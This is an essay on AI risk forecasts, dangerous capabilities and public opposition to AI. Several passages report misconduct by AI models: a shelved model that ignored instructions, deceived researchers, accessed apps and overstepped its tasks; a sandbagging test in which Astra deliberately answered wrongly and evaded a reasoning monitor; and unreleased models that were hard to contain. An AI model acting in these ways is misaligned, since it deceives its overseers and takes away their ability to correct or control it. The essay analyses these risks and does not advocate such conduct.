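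In the race model, a 65% chance of catastrophic capabilities within 13 months corresponds to a mean wait of about a year. If refusal is still four years away on average, it comes first about one time in five. If the mean wait for the capabilities is instead two and a half years, the middle of Hassabis's range, refusal comes first 38% of the time.

Each man works for a company that sells AI, which gives him a reason to sound confident. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, checked how such predictions had done over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. Events that the leaders expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's forecast by the same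 factor turns two to three years into two to nine. This is only a rough guide, because it applies a rule for short predictions to a long one. With a nine-year wait, refusal would come first 69% of the time. Uncertainty about AI progress alone therefore moves that chance from about 20% to about 70%.

Some dangerous capabilities already exist. A model can be good at hacking or virology long before it can do everything a person can, so general intelligence is also the wrong milestone for some dangers.

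Hacking is the clearest example of such a capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the first of the company's models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In one test on flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, it found and used two that nobody had reported. It also built an attack that ran commands on the computer when a hardened browser opened a file.

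OpenAI released Astra two days later, with safeguards. In the company's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model itself, although OpenAI also has further filters and monitors. A week earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and others had signed a letter predicting that AI cyberattacks would become more numerous and more complicated in the coming months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

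AI can also find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. In July, Anthropic reported that its researchers had used a model to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI that unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies do not consider this an immediate threat to the public and are withholding their methods. The newer post-quantum standards are unaffected, and both companies now plan to switch their systems to them by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

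The evidence on biology is less certain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "High" for biological and chemical risk, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. On 322 questions about what had gone wrong in virology experiments, Astra scored 56%, while 36 expert virologists averaged 22%. It also passed the threshold on two of three other tests, but OpenAI thinks two of the tests it passed may now be too easy to be informative. OpenAI calls the rating precautionary, and laboratory studies could still overturn it. Answering questions well doesn't prove that a beginner could follow the advice in a lab. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four tests for a higher level, at which a model could help experts create new kinds of threat.

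| Dangerous capability | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting unknown security flaws without step-by-step guidance | Exists, in a model on sale behind safeguards |
| Finding weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Exists, in unreleased models |
| Helping novices make known biological weapons | OpenAI assumes so as a precaution |
| Helping experts design new biological weapons | OpenAI's tests did not find it in Astra |
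| Escaping human control for good | No known case, though agents have got out of tests |

For hacking, the capability came before the limits, since no law had limited the training of such models by the time Astra existed. Whether hacking counts as catastrophic depends on the target. Most cyberattacks cost money and kill nobody, but an attack on hospitals or a power grid could kill many people. For new biological weapons and a lasting loss of control, either the capability or the limits could still come first, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell.

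### Models the public never sees

The limits people imposed in 2026 fell on data centers and products. But much of what was most alarming that year happened before any customer had the model, so a boycott or a school ban would not have prevented it. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. The cryptographic weaknesses came out of the companies' pre-release tests. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

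Mills's November report draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. The sources said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff consider the problem fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. The sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But neither company denied the problem. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment.

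The staff are also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. That would stop customers from misusing them, but Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It would also leave a few companies with abilities that nobody else has, not even the governments that might want to check those companies.

Public hostility makes keeping a model internal more attractive to a company, but an internal model brings in less money. Mills describes how a company could keep the model internal and sell products that draw on it for business, science or mathematics. The public would have less to refuse, and the company would still have income for the next training run.

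A company can hold back a model when no law requires it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that, for safety reasons, it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* account in which the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

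Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding computers instead of solving a task, GPT-5.6 Sol had attempted an attack 56% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never had. The next version failed the company's standard, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence that public tolerance limits AI. The company's own tests prompted the decision. Fear of a scandal may have contributed, but nothing OpenAI published shows that it did. The decision also kept the model from customers only after it had been trained, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale in November.

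The race model can account for refusals that miss the dangerous activity. Suppose the public refuses some part of AI every four years on average, but only one refusal in four applies to training or internal deployment. The average wait for one that does is then 16 years, and the chance that it comes before a capability expected in three years is 3/19, or 16%. If the refusal also needs a year to take effect, the chance is 11%.

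### Limits that reach inside the companies

The companies themselves imposed the interruptions to training in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. On August 28 it restarted a large run that it had held back for longer, though still only for weeks.

These limits come from OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards before release for a model with a High capability, and during development for one with a Critical capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends the safeguards, management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outsiders have no vote, so the public can influence these limits only by making the company worry about its reputation or future laws.

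OpenAI has since proposed going further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed the end of GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. The paper treats the "safety cases" used in the aviation and nuclear industries as a model, but concedes that AI cannot yet match their rigor. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A legislature could turn such proposals into law. Governments already license laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, even though those laboratories sell nothing to the public, so there is a precedent for regulating work done inside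 a laboratory.

Any such law depends on someone noticing that a model has become dangerous, and that is getting harder. For Astra's system card, OpenAI's researchers told the model to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. The researchers have not shown that Astra would do this unprompted, but they concluded that they probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did. A model could therefore gain a dangerous capability before its developer or voters knew.

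### Moving abroad

A national limit can also fail because the activity moves to another country, and attitudes differ enough between countries to make that plausible. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In a 2026 column for the Daily Friend, the South African business professor Steven Boykey Sidley cites a 2025 Stanford report in which 83% of people in China and 39% in the United States saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. He argues that the Western backlash could hand the technology to China, which has made AI national policy and has no comparable public resistance.

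China is unlikely to take the lead in AI quickly, because it has much less computing power. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger would have to grow about fourteenfold to match it, which would take almost four years if Horinger doubled every year and Colossus 2 didn't grow. Sidley writes that China has already caught up in most areas of AI technology, which is hard to reconcile with that gap, at least for chips.

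A rival could build a dangerous model without the world's largest data center. It only has to reach the level at which a model could, say, help design a new pathogen, and that level doesn't depend on who is ahead. If the second-best developer is six months behind and can continue, banning only the leader delays the first dangerous model by about six months. The delay might be longer, since a follower that learns from the leader's products would have less to copy. Chinese developers may also be able to spread a training run over several sites, so the size of their largest data center probably understates what they can do.

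Moving an American AI laboratory abroad is harder than using a foreign chatbot. A developer that leaves the United States needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, the power to run them and staff willing to move. Countries whose publics are enthusiastic about AI could offer land and electricity, but the US government controls exports of the best American chips, and Congress can regulate an American company's work abroad. The objection that AI will move overseas is therefore strong against bans on products but weaker against limits on training, at least for the next few years. The objection to training limits grows stronger as other countries build up their own supply of chips.

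Sidley also claims that the winner of the race takes everything. That would be a good reason to hurry if the main danger were Chinese control of AI, but if the main danger is a model that nobody controls, a country gains nothing by building it first.

### Whether early opposition helps

The case for early opposition is that it gains time. Experience with chatbot laws could help legislatures act faster when a law on training becomes urgent, and refusing data centers could delay the next frontier model. In the illustrative race, delaying the capability by half a year raises the chance that refusal comes first from 43% to 47%. The gain is small, but the extra time is valuable even if refusal never comes.

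In cryptography, companies and governments know what to replace and what to replace it with, so each month before an attacker finds the same weaknesses lets them protect more systems. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI argue for continuing research because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That reasoning applies to a flaw that already exists and that someone else could find, but not to a model that escapes its operators, which is a danger only if someone builds it. Mills's sources said that researchers had found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models, so extra time helps with that danger only if people use it to look for one.

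Opposition could also slow AI without any law. If working on AI became shameful, companies would lose recruits, investors and suppliers. There was little sign of this in 2026. Worried employees signed letters or talked to reporters, and investment in AI infrastructure stayed high.

The opposing view is that early public resistance stops mild uses of AI but not dangerous ones. For example, a city's ban on a homework chatbot doesn't restrict a model that finds flaws in encryption. Events in 2026 largely support this view, because the public won fights over data centers and product features while the most capable models kept improving out of public view.

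A related worry is that a pause could make the next jump in capabilities larger. If a government halts training for two years while companies go on buying chips, the first run after the halt can use all of them at once, and people will have less experience with intermediate models. Refusing data centers avoids this problem by limiting the buildup of computing power, so a pause on training is safer if it also covers the construction of new capacity.

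There is less evidence that early opposition provokes a counter-reaction. People who lose a useful tool may turn against regulation, but the counter-reaction in 2026 came from companies and their political committees, and most voters did not join it. That could change if a ban took away something that hundreds of millions of people use every week. No American government has yet tried such a ban for more than a few weeks.
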